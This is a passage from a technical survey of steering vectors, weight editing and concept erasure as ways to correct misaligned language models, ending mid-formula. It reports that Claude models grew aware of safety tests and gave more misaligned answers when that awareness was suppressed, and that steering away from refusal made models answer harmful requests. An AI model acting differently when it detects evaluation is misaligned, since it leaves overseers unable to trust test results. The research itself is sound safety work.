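Daniel Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model. They compared answers by their logits, the raw scores a language model gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the opposite answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a line through the results and called its slope the "steerability". If the difference is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the slope is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended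 effect on that question.

For all 40 behaviours, the slopes varied widely between questions, and some were negative. For several behaviours, steering moved the answers to almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. The slopes for corrigibility questions mostly clustered around one positive value, whereas those for questions about short-sighted reward-seeking tended to form two separate clusters.

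Even these figures overstate how reliably steering works, because a slope summarises the whole range of strengths. For example, scores of 0, 2 and 1 at strengths −1, 0 and 1 give a positive slope of 0.5, even though raising the strength from 0 to 1 lowered the score. A question can therefore count as steerable and still violate Millidge's requirement.

Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the format of the answers. Their data used A and B equally often for the answer that shows the behaviour, but this balancing didn't stop the vectors from working better with one letter than with the other. Which letter worked better depended on the behaviour. In sets with yes-or-no answers, the vectors usually worked better when "Yes" was the answer that showed the behaviour. These format effects explained a large part of the variation for some behaviours, but for others most of it remained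 unexplained.

They also built vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones too, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both sets of prompts. This is a problem for correcting a misaligned model, because the correction is needed when the model is behaving differently from normal.

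### Predicting which vectors will work

Operators could tolerate some unsteerable behaviours if they could identify them in advance. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, Braun (2025) looked for signs of unsteerability in the activations used to build the vectors. He used 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama 2 model, building each vector from 250 pairs of examples and testing it on 500 questions. Steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

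Steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way on datasets whose activation differences pointed in similar directions. Braun measured this by the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so adding the average to the activations moves them in a direction that matches neither example well.

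Separation between the two groups of activations was also a useful sign. Braun projected the activations for both kinds of answer onto the steering direction and computed

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

which is the distance between the group averages in units of their typical spread. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a d′ of 4 means that a cut-off halfway between them misplaces about 2% of the examples. At a d′ of 1 it misplaces about 31%. Behaviours with well-separated groups were easier to steer.

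Better training data did not solve the problem. For most datasets, the steering direction changed little after about 150 training pairs. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. For the same behaviour, different prompt styles could produce vectors almost at right angles (cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86), yet all the styles performed about equally well and mostly failed on the same behaviours. He concludes that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction, so adding one fixed vector approximates them poorly.

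He found that prompts with instructions produced differences that agreed much more closely, but the vectors built from them steered no better. Agreement seems to be informative when comparing behaviours using the same style of prompt. Rewriting the prompts to increase agreement would not improve the vector.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) separates steering failures by cause. Billa uses the "logit lens", which takes the activations at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the model's last layer into a choice of token. The share of prompts on which this gives the right token shows how far the information at that layer is already in a form the output can use. Billa also trains a small nonlinear network to correct the activations before applying the same step. If this works where the plain logit lens fails, the layer contains the information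 in a form the output cannot yet use.

When both measurements are low, the model has not represented the concept at that layer, and Billa argues that no steering method can work there. When only the trained network succeeds, steering with a difference of averages fails, though a nonlinear method might still work. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the trained network could recover the answers to geography questions perfectly, while the logit lens never got above 28%. When the logit lens succeeds too, ordinary steering works.

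Billa tested the prediction by building families of prompts with two possible kinds of answer and steering the model from one to the other. Across 24 families and five models, the best logit-lens score predicted the steering effect with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91, where 1 means two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Prompts about which continent a place is in scored high, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Prompts about whether a number is odd or even scored near zero, and steering changed the probability by less than 0.01.

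This success depends on matched prompts. When the families differed in format and number of answers, the correlation fell to a statistically insignificant 0.18. The answers were also single words or numbers, whereas sycophancy or deceit can take many forms. Steering worked only in late layers for the factual concepts in Gemma, but vectors for corrigibility and refusal in Llama 2 work best around the middle layers. Billa's method is therefore more useful as evidence about why factual steering fails than as a test to apply to misaligned behaviour now.

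### How far a model can be steered before it loses ability

Steering that changes behaviour as intended may still reduce a model's abilities too much. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) examines how much steering can change behaviour if the model may lose only a fixed amount of ability. He tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) on the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had studied. He tried to increase and to decrease each behaviour, which makes 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

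Raj divided the questions about each behaviour into three parts. He built the steering vectors from the first part and used the second to choose the layer. At that layer he tried strengths from −2 to 2 and tested the model's abilities on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a text). A strength was acceptable only if, on every test, the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the permitted loss. He chose the acceptable strength with the largest effect on behaviour, or zero if none helped. He then froze the settings, so that a failure could not lead to a new choice, and ran them on the third part of the behaviour questions and on new questions from the three ability tests. This avoids the overly optimistic results that come from choosing settings and reporting results on the same data.

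The effects on behaviour largely carried over to new questions. The average gain, measured as the change in the probability of the targeted answer, was 0.125 at selection and 0.124 on new questions. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945 across 109 distinct settings. A correction of average size would therefore lower the probability of a bad answer from, say, 60% to about 48%, which is useful but far from a complete fix.

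Steering was less successful at preserving ability. The table shows how many settings passed both final tests, which required a reliable improvement in behaviour and no more than the permitted loss of accuracy.

| Permitted loss (percentage points) | Combinations with any steering | Passed both tests | Share of steered combinations | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
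| 3 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Raj reports the fourth column, which excludes combinations that the procedure left unsteered. Under the 1-point limit, it left 32 of the 56 combinations unsteered, so the last column better indicates how often an operator would get a usable correction. Of the 24 steered combinations at this limit, 23 kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 kept the model's ability within bounds.

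Some of these failures may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than a real loss of accuracy. Suppose steering changes the result on 8% of 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The true loss is zero, but the confidence interval extends more than one point below zero, so the setting fails a one-point limit. Raj acknowledges this problem with the strictest limit. The problem matters less with a 3-point limit, but more than a quarter of the steered settings still failed one test or the other at that limit.

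Failure rates varied by model. At the 3-point limit, 12 of 14 settings passed in Qwen and 8 of 14 in Mistral. The ranking changed at the 1-point limit, where 4 of Mistral's 5 steered settings passed and none of Llama 2's 3 did.

Raj also checked that the effects came from the direction of each vector and not just from disturbing the model. He replaced the vectors with random ones of the same length, with vectors built from examples with shuffled labels, and with random vectors adjusted to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. All three kinds had average effects close to zero. This is good evidence that the original vectors carry information about the behaviour, though they may also disturb the model in other ways.

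The procedure protected only the abilities it measured. Under the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. The test used only 64 problems, so each was worth 1.6 points, and the drop was clear in only 14 of the 56 conditions when each was considered separately. The average drop is still large compared with the 3-point limit on the protected tests. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.63%, and by more when the push was larger relative to the residual stream.

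GSM8K may be more fragile because the model has to write out a solution over many tokens. Steering acts on every token, and an early mistake spoils the rest of the solution. In the three protected tests, the model only has to choose between given answers. If this is the reason, multiple-choice tests will tend to underestimate how much steering harms performance on the long tasks that people increasingly use these models for.

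### From multiple choice to free text

The same concern applies to the behaviours. With the frozen settings from the 3-point limit, Raj tested 24 open questions each for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination (making things up). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers without being told which were steered, on a scale from 0 to 4 where a higher grade means more of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | No steering | Steered to increase it |
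|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose when steered up and fell when steered down. Refusal fell when steered down but did not rise when steered up. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered, so the vector meant to make the models more factual made them slightly less so. In the error equation from the start of this reference, g has the wrong sign here, so correction increases the error. Any sufficiently strong steering may make a model less accurate, and that damage may have outweighed the intended effect. However, the differences for hallucination are small, and nobody compared the grades with human judgements.

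Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens on 7 of the 24 questions when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. A multiple-choice test cannot detect this failure to finish. Raj left these questions out of the grading, so the table covers only complete answers.

Steering is not always less effective in free text, as the sycophancy result shows, and the vectors also had some effect on unfamiliar material. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on questions about politics, and vice versa. The effect kept its intended sign in 14 of 16 cases, but vectors that had clearly worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half of their strength on the other. Hallucination vectors moved answers the right way in 7 of 8 cases on new multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, but failed when the models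 had to write their own answers. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a review by researchers who had run several such tests, had already urged the field to evaluate steering in open-ended text and to report the damage to general performance.

### Side effects on other behaviours

A loss of mathematical ability is easy to measure, but a correction can also change how a model treats its users or what it says about politics, which is easier to miss. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) call such side effects entanglement in *SteeringSafety*. Their benchmark, which first appeared in 2025 as SteeringControl, measures how steering one kind of behaviour affects eight others. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with three aims: to stop the model refusing harmful requests, reduce hallucination and reduce social bias.

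They measure success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so a rise from 80% to 90% counts as half. For side effects, they square the change on each of the other datasets, average the squares and take the root:

entanglement = √( (1/n) · Σ (steered score − original score)² )

Changes of +3, −4 and 0 points have a root mean square of 2.9. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also makes an unintended improvement count the same as damage.

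Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, by more than 10 points on average in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Scores for social behaviour, which covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, posing as human-like and prolonging conversations, fell by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political opinions by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model, so an operator could not have predicted even the direction from results on another model.

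Reasoning scores, by contrast, changed by less than 2 points. This may well be compatible with the loss in mathematics that Raj found, because two differences in method would make the loss look smaller in *SteeringSafety*. Its main reasoning tests are multiple-choice, and its standard procedure discards any setting that changes the model's next-token predictions on harmless prompts by more than a set amount.

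In at least one respect, these figures overstate the danger for someone trying to correct a model. The most effective intervention in the benchmark was removing refusals, which makes a model worse. Siu and colleagues did not test steering towards refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. Interventions meant to improve the model were weaker. Bias steering achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement, and reducing unsupported factual claims worked well in Llama but hardly at all in Gemma and Qwen. Successful steering against hallucination usually had few side effects, but in some cases they were large.

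Conditional steering, which steers only when the prompt's activations resemble those of the target cases, gave a better balance between effectiveness and side effects. For refusal, it was as effective as steering without any safeguard, with side effects close to those of the filtered procedure. It did worse for bias because the prompts looked too much like ordinary ones, so it steered when it should not have. It also did not always prevent serious harm. Even with the condition in place, steering Llama not to contradict the text it had been given made it more willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgement.

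Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause, though their experiments do not establish this. On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.2, a push of length 5 along one also moves the activations by 1 along the other.

Raj's measurements give this explanation some support but suggest that overlap accounts for only a small part of the side effects. He steered each of the seven behaviours and measured the other six, at seven depths in four models, always with a push one fifth as long as a typical activation. Vectors that pointed in similar directions did tend to move each other's behaviours the same way, with a rank correlation of 0.29. But the amount of overlap was almost unrelated to the size of the side effect, with a correlation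 of 0.04. Comparing two vectors at one layer doesn't account for how later layers transform the push before it reaches the output, so an operator has to test an intervention to find its side effects.

### Steering compared with prompting

A system prompt also changes behaviour without changing the weights, and it is simpler to write. AxBench (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared prompting with many steering methods at bringing a given concept into a model's answers. Prompting did best, and steering with sparse autoencoders did worse than several much simpler methods. The sparse autoencoder result disappointed researchers who had expected interpretable components to be good for controlling models.

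Wu's group later trained the intervention to make wanted answers more likely than unwanted ones, instead of taking a difference of average activations (*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, 2025). This brought steering substantially closer to prompting's performance on the same benchmark but did not surpass it.

How much this comparison with prompting matters depends on the fault. Prompting has an advantage when the task is to bring a concept into a text, because a cooperative model can do that when asked. A misaligned model might not follow an instruction to behave well, and a user can try to talk a model out of its instructions. Steering does not depend on the model's cooperation in that way. Prompting and steering can also work together, as they did for corrigibility in Llama 2. A developer should probably try a prompt first, then judge a steering vector by what it adds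 to the prompt's effect.

### Steering in developers' tests of their own models

Anthropic has used steering on much larger models, mainly to check whether safety tests measure the right thing. A model that detects a test may behave well only during that test, in which case the result will overstate its safety. If experimenters can suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, they can compare its behaviour with and without that representation.

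Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers steered it along sparse autoencoder latents related to evaluation, and along directions made by contrasting statements that a scenario was real with statements that it was fictional. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model had become increasingly aware of tests late in its training, and the evaluation latents had become more active. With steering, the model remarked less often that it was being tested and sometimes gave more misaligned answers. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, an essay on LessWrong, puts the change in the rate of misalignment at 0% to 8%.

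The assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, includes a similar experiment. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a critical commentary, reports that suppressing these directions again increased misaligned behaviour, most of all cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes related work on Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to a limited group in April 2026. Anthropic looked for awareness that the model did not express in words and tested whether suppressing that awareness changed its behaviour.

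These experiments show that directions inside a frontier model can affect safety-relevant behaviour, and that an ordinary test can miss some of that behaviour. They do not show that the whole increase comes from a loss of test awareness. The steering may have weakened the model's good behaviour directly, for instance by suppressing refusals, which would also increase cooperation with misuse. Steering against hallucination had a comparable side effect in smaller models, where it shifted political opinions. Steering with random vectors of the same size, as in Raj's study, helps to rule out general disturbance, but it can't rule out that the chosen direction encodes caution as well as test awareness.

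In the Mythos assessment, the effect of some latents also changed with how strongly they were activated. *Split Personality* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) describes latents for security risks and policy violations that were active while the model searched for passwords and similar credentials. At low activation, these latents raised the chance of a violation by making the idea more prominent, while at high activation they had a different role. Someone who strengthened such a latent slightly to make the model more careful could therefore encourage the violation. A label such as "policy violation" describes only what a latent responds to, so an operator would have to measure its effect at each strength separately.

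Most of the failure rates in this section come from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the experiments on frontier models measured different things. Some patterns carry over between small models. Tan and colleagues found that largely the same behaviours were steerable in Llama and Qwen. Billa used measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict which concepts would steer well in an 8-billion-parameter one, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Siu and colleagues found a similar ranking of methods across three sizes of Qwen. Settings carry over less well. In Raj's study, the best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen.

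A developer could reasonably use results on small models to choose which methods to try and which side effects to look for, but the numbers are a poor guide to frontier models. Billa found that in one family of models, the number of steerable concepts rose with model size from 5 of 23 to 9 of 23, then levelled off. Larger models might therefore be somewhat easier to steer, but they might also be better at recovering from steering. Until developers publish results for each prompt and the effects on unrelated abilities, outsiders can't know how often steering a frontier model shifts its behaviour in the wrong direction.

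## Editing weights directly

Unlike steering, model editing makes one calculated, lasting change to the weights. Researchers developed it to correct individual facts without retraining, and almost all tests of it concern facts. It would help with a misaligned model only if the same calculation could also change a disposition such as sycophancy. That is harder than correcting a fact, and even edits to facts can go wrong.

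### One fact as a key and a value

The most common approach, locate-then-edit, treats a feed-forward layer as a key-value memory. The key k is the list of activations inside the layer, and a matrix W turns it into the value Wk. In an example from *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), the key encodes the browser Chrome, and the value encodes the fact that Google developed it. To make the model name Apple instead, the editor changes W so that the same key retrieves a new value v.

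The key comes from the activations at the last token of the subject ("rome" in "Chrome"), averaged over several opening texts. To find the new value, the editor freezes the weights and uses gradient descent to search for a vector that makes "Apple" a likely continuation of "Chrome was developed by". A formula then gives the change in the weights.

The change Δ must close the gap between the new value and the current one, so Δk = v − Wk. Many matrices satisfy this, and the natural choice is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries. The condition fixes the dot product of each row of Δ with k, and the shortest vector with a given dot product with k points along k. Every row is therefore a multiple of k, which gives

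Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in 2022. The method is named for the rank-one matrix it adds to a model's weights, which is a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector.

Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, so that every key retrieves itself, and the editor wants k = (1, 0) to retrieve v = (0, 1). The gap v − Wk is (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), and the key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But the key (1, 1), which nobody meant to edit, now gives (0, 2) instead of (1, 1).

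An edit for key k can also shift the outputs for other keys, an effect called interference. The shift for another key k′ equals the gap between the desired and current outputs for k, times (kᵀk′)/(kᵀk), so only keys at right angles to k are unaffected. Real keys overlap a good deal. Park and colleagues point out that the keys of many subjects share components, such as one for being a proper noun, so an edit to Chrome can affect unrelated names. Their method removes the shared components from the key before computing the edit.

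ROME reduces interference by weighting the update with the inverse covariance of keys. Let C be the average of k₀k₀ᵀ over keys k₀ collected from ordinary text. Instead of the smallest Δ, the editor looks for the one that disturbs those keys least, which is

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose the two coordinates of a key are usually almost equal, so that C has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. After the weighted edit, the key (1, 1) gives (0.9, 1.1), which is close to its original value. But the key (0, 1), which the simpler formula left unchanged, now gives (0.9, 0.1). The weighting protects common keys but disturbs rare ones more, so the edit's side effects depend heavily on the text used to estimate C.

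### Many facts at once

MEMIT, which Meng's group published in 2023, edits many facts together. The editor collects their keys as the columns of a matrix K and the gaps as the columns of R. An exact solution might disturb too much else, so MEMIT balances the error on the new facts against the disturbance to ordinary keys, with λ as the price of disturbance. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, write the solution as

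Δ = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λC)⁻¹

With a single key of length 1 and C equal to the identity, this closes 1/(1 + λ) of the gap, or 80% when λ = 0.25. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

AlphaEdit, from Junfeng Fang and colleagues (2025), replaces the price with a prohibition. Let K₀ hold the keys of the knowledge to preserve. The directions at right angles to all of these keys form their null space, and a matrix P projects onto it. AlphaEdit allows only updates that act within this space. Since PK₀ = 0, such an update adds nothing to the output for any preserved key, however large it is. The solution is

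Δ = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + λI)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which have only the softer protection of a penalty.

In the two-dimensional example, protecting the key (1, 1) leaves one free direction, (1, −1). An edit along it can still send (1, 0) to (0, 1) without changing the output for (1, 1). If the editor also protects (0, 1), no free direction remains and no edit is possible. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but each new fact still has to fit into the directions the protected keys leave free.

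AlphaEdit's guarantee is mathematically sound for a single matrix, but real networks don't fully meet its conditions. As Sugawara and Okada explain, the preserved keys extend at least slightly in every direction, so an exact null space usually does not exist. AlphaEdit instead uses the directions in which those keys are weakest, so its edits still slightly change the layer's outputs for them. Edits to lower layers also change the keys that reach higher layers.

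The guarantee also does not cover knowledge whose keys are missing from K₀, so edits can badly damage that knowledge. Editors usually take the preserved keys from Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to make 20,000 edits to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in one batch. The edited model solved 10.9% of the GSM8K mathematics problems when the keys came from Wikipedia, and 79.9% when they came from text that the model had generated itself, starting from a single random token. Generating this text takes about two hours per model and requires no change to the editing method, so much of the damage seems avoidable. For a safety correction, the preserved text would also have to include situations in which the model refuses or admits uncertainty, which are rare in an encyclopaedia.

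The protection can also fail when several teams combine edits they computed separately. Sugawara and Okada divided 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten simulated institutions and merged the updates with a rule designed for MEMIT. Edit success fell from 97% to 80%, and up to 14% of the merged update lay outside the null space, although each separate update had stayed almost entirely within it. A merging rule derived from AlphaEdit's own formula recovered most of the loss.

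### Thousands of edits in a row

A feedback loop that corrects a model after every round of change would edit it repeatedly, so cumulative damage matters more than the success of any one edit. Fang's group tested AlphaEdit on up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the published results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. They used CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements, and counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded.

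| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%, so at 5,000 edits all four models had apparently lost any preference for the new facts. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the strange recovery of GPT-J and, in part, of Llama 3 8B was real or an artefact of the evaluation.

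General language ability held up to about 3,000 edits, as in the original study, and declined more gradually after that. In Llama 3 8B, the most capable of the four models, the score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. But not every ability is this stable. Kwon and colleagues found that after 5,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits with Wikipedia keys, Qwen3-8B solved 0.2% of GSM8K math problems, compared with 56.6% with self-generated keys.

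Editing also damaged refusal behaviour. Suresh and Hariharan measured this with XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B's score stayed stable until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. The other three models started with lower scores and changed little after an early drop. The evidence of this damage therefore comes mainly from one model, but it is still concerning because the edits had nothing to do with safety.

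AlphaEdit also worked unevenly on newer architectures. After 2,000 edits, it succeeded on 99.8% of facts in Qwen 2.5 3B but only 45% in Gemma 2 2B. Gemma rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan think this may break the method's assumption that a change in W carries over linearly. Success was 49% in Microsoft's Phi-3, but the measurement itself may have failed, because even before the edits the test showed almost no difference in probability between right and wrong answers for this model.

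The edited models often generated incoherent text, even though their scores for the probability of the right answer matched the published scores. Suresh and Hariharan found a bug in the released code for generating text, but fixing it did not make the edited models coherent. They could not determine whether another bug or the editing itself was responsible.

### What success means when the model writes its own answer

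Standard tests of edited models used teacher forcing, which means they supplied the correct earlier words of the answer each time the model predicted the next one. A model that would have gotten the first word wrong could still score well on the rest. The tests also cut the model's output to the length of the right answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed how much both practices had inflated the results.

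Yang and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly, edited in the right answers and asked the questions again under normal conditions. Six editing methods, each applied to one fact at a time, succeeded on an average of 38.5% of questions in Llama 2 7B, while the older test gave scores of around 96%. The next table shows the scores of ROME and MEMIT on Llama 3 8B as they made the test more realistic. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

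| Test condition | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing, output cut to length | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another model judges the whole answer, not matching words | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Measured success drops most when the model is allowed to finish its answer. Edited models often gave the new answer and then repeated it or added something false. One model, edited to name Mary Kom as the first woman nominated to India's upper house, went on to describe her boxing career. Some users would accept that, so a strict judge may understate how often the edit itself worked, but a correction is of limited use if it disrupts the rest of the answer.

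Under the same realistic conditions, the average success rate after 1,000 consecutive edits was about 9%. Most of this came from a method based on fine-tuning, which averaged 40%, while ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2% of questions. Later edits had overwritten earlier ones, and new edits also became less likely to work.

*Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEdit, which that comparison left out, on medical exam questions. On one of the paper's two question sets, single edits to Llama 3.1 8B corrected 44% of the answers. The edited model was right only 31% of the time when a new clinical case required the same knowledge, and it got 13% of the unrelated questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Editing in an explanation along with the answer improved the results of several editors by up to 11.3%. This suggests that part of the problem is the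 target of the edit, since a bare answer gives the model little to generalise from.

### Facts that depend on other facts

If a model is edited to say that a footballer has moved to a new club, his league and coach may need to change too, while his nationality should stay the same. Researchers call an edit's effects on related facts ripple effects. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured these effects in GPT-J with five editing methods. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so. But 64.7% of the related facts that the model had previously gotten right and should have kept became wrong.

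AlphaEdit did somewhat better than average on the first measure, at 66.8%, but had the worst result of the five on the second, at 71.2%, although it is designed to protect existing knowledge. The likely reason is that the key encodes only the subject. A transformer processes text from left to right, so the key at the last token of the footballer's name is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention his club or his nationality. AlphaEdit has to change that key to edit one fact, so it cannot protect the key for the other.

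Huang and colleagues developed a method that chooses the new values for related facts together and rejects edits that look too risky, about 4% of them. In Llama 3 8B it scored between 58% and 73% on five measures of ripple effects, better than every competing method on all five. But all the methods were given the neighbouring facts to change and those to keep. Someone can list these for a false belief about a football club, but it is much harder to list what should follow if a model stopped believing, say, that its users want flattery.

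An older finding casts doubt on the "locate" part of locate-then-edit. Meng's group chose which layers to edit by causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a sentence and then restores internal activations one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues compared the tracing results with the success of edits at different layers. According to the essay *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, they found that editing accuracy did not seem to depend on whether the edit was made where the model stores the fact. An edit can therefore succeed without anyone knowing where the fact is stored, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the location has been found.

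### From facts to dispositions

Yang and colleagues mention work that went beyond editing facts, using the method to reduce social bias or to insert harmful content. But a disposition lacks much of what makes a fact convenient to edit. The prompt "Chrome was developed by" has a subject at a known token and a short correct answer, while sycophancy can occur in response to almost any message and in almost any wording.

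Under the rank-one formula, an edit changes the layer's output for any key k′ by the gap v − Wk, multiplied by how far k′ extends along k. This amounts to adding a steering vector, scaled by how strongly k is present in the layer's input. To correct a disposition such as sycophancy this way, an editor would need a key that is present whenever the model is about to flatter someone and absent otherwise. The edit would then face the same difficulties as ordinary steering, including behaviours that do not correspond to a single direction.

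Weight arithmetic avoids the search for a key. In the version that Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed in 2025, the experimenter fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another copy to show its opposite. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies, the difference between them can be added to the original weights θ or subtracted from them:

θ ← θ + α(θ₊ − θ₋)

This method applies the idea of contrastive activation addition to weights instead of activations. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's largely cancels whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the training examples.

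The method can change every weight that the fine-tuning changed, so it is not limited to one layer or to one direction in the residual stream. Unlike with ordinary fine-tuning, the operator can choose the strength after training, and can undo the change exactly by subtracting it. For small α, the effect on any smooth measure of behaviour is roughly proportional to α, which meets Millidge's modest requirement. This proportionality need not hold for large changes, because a neural network is not linear in its weights. The difference may also contain side effects that only one of the two copies acquired, and there are too many weights to find them by inspection. The failure rates for ROME and AlphaEdit do not apply to this method, so it needs its own tests.

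The essay on editing and AI safety argues that editing facts is not an alignment strategy. Its example is a chatbot whose developers want to stop it from helping people find poisonous mushrooms, so they edit every association between these mushrooms and the places where they grow. The edits don't change the model's goals. If it has the goal of harming its users, it can still exaggerate the benefits of foraging or claim that governments have eradicated the dangerous species. It can also relearn the missing facts from a document that a user pastes into the conversation. And nobody could compile a complete list of the associations to edit.

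The argument is strong in the case it was meant for, where the model already has a harmful goal. It is weaker when editing is used to limit misuse, because the danger then comes from the user, and the model has no reason to work around the edit. Removing knowledge to limit misuse is usually called unlearning, and it raises separate problems.

Under a proposal by the alignment researcher John Wentworth called "retargeting the search", developers should edit a model's goal, which could correct behavior that editing individual facts could not. The proposal assumes that a capable model contains a general process that searches for ways to reach a target. If interpretability tools could identify how the model represents that target, developers could replace it with a single edit and leave the model's other abilities in place.

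The reply depends on two assumptions that factual editing does not support. The first is that the network has a separate representation of its goal, but its behaviour might come from many learned habits that add up to something goal-like. The second is that finding such a representation would tell developers where an edit would succeed, and the work of Hase and colleagues suggests it would not. Developers would also have to check whether replacing the goal had changed the model's plans, a ripple test with far more serious consequences than one for a factual edit.

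## Removing a concept from a model

Developers can also try to remove something from a model without replacing it. Researchers use "removal" and "erasure" for three different operations. Concept erasure changes the activations so that classifiers of a certain kind cannot determine whether a concept is present. Directional ablation removes the activations' component along one direction. Unlearning trains a model until it loses a body of knowledge or an ability. Success at one does not imply success at another. A concept that a simple classifier can't detect may still influence the output, and a model that has stopped showing an ability may still have it.

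### Making a concept unreadable

Most work on concept erasure comes from fairness research, where the aim might be to stop a hiring model from using an applicant's gender. Erasure is meant to prevent a classifier, called a reader, from predicting the concept from the model's activations. A linear reader predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the activations' coordinates.

Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection in 2020. The experimenter trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, and the classifier's weights w give a direction that predicts it well. Multiplying every activation by

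P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw)

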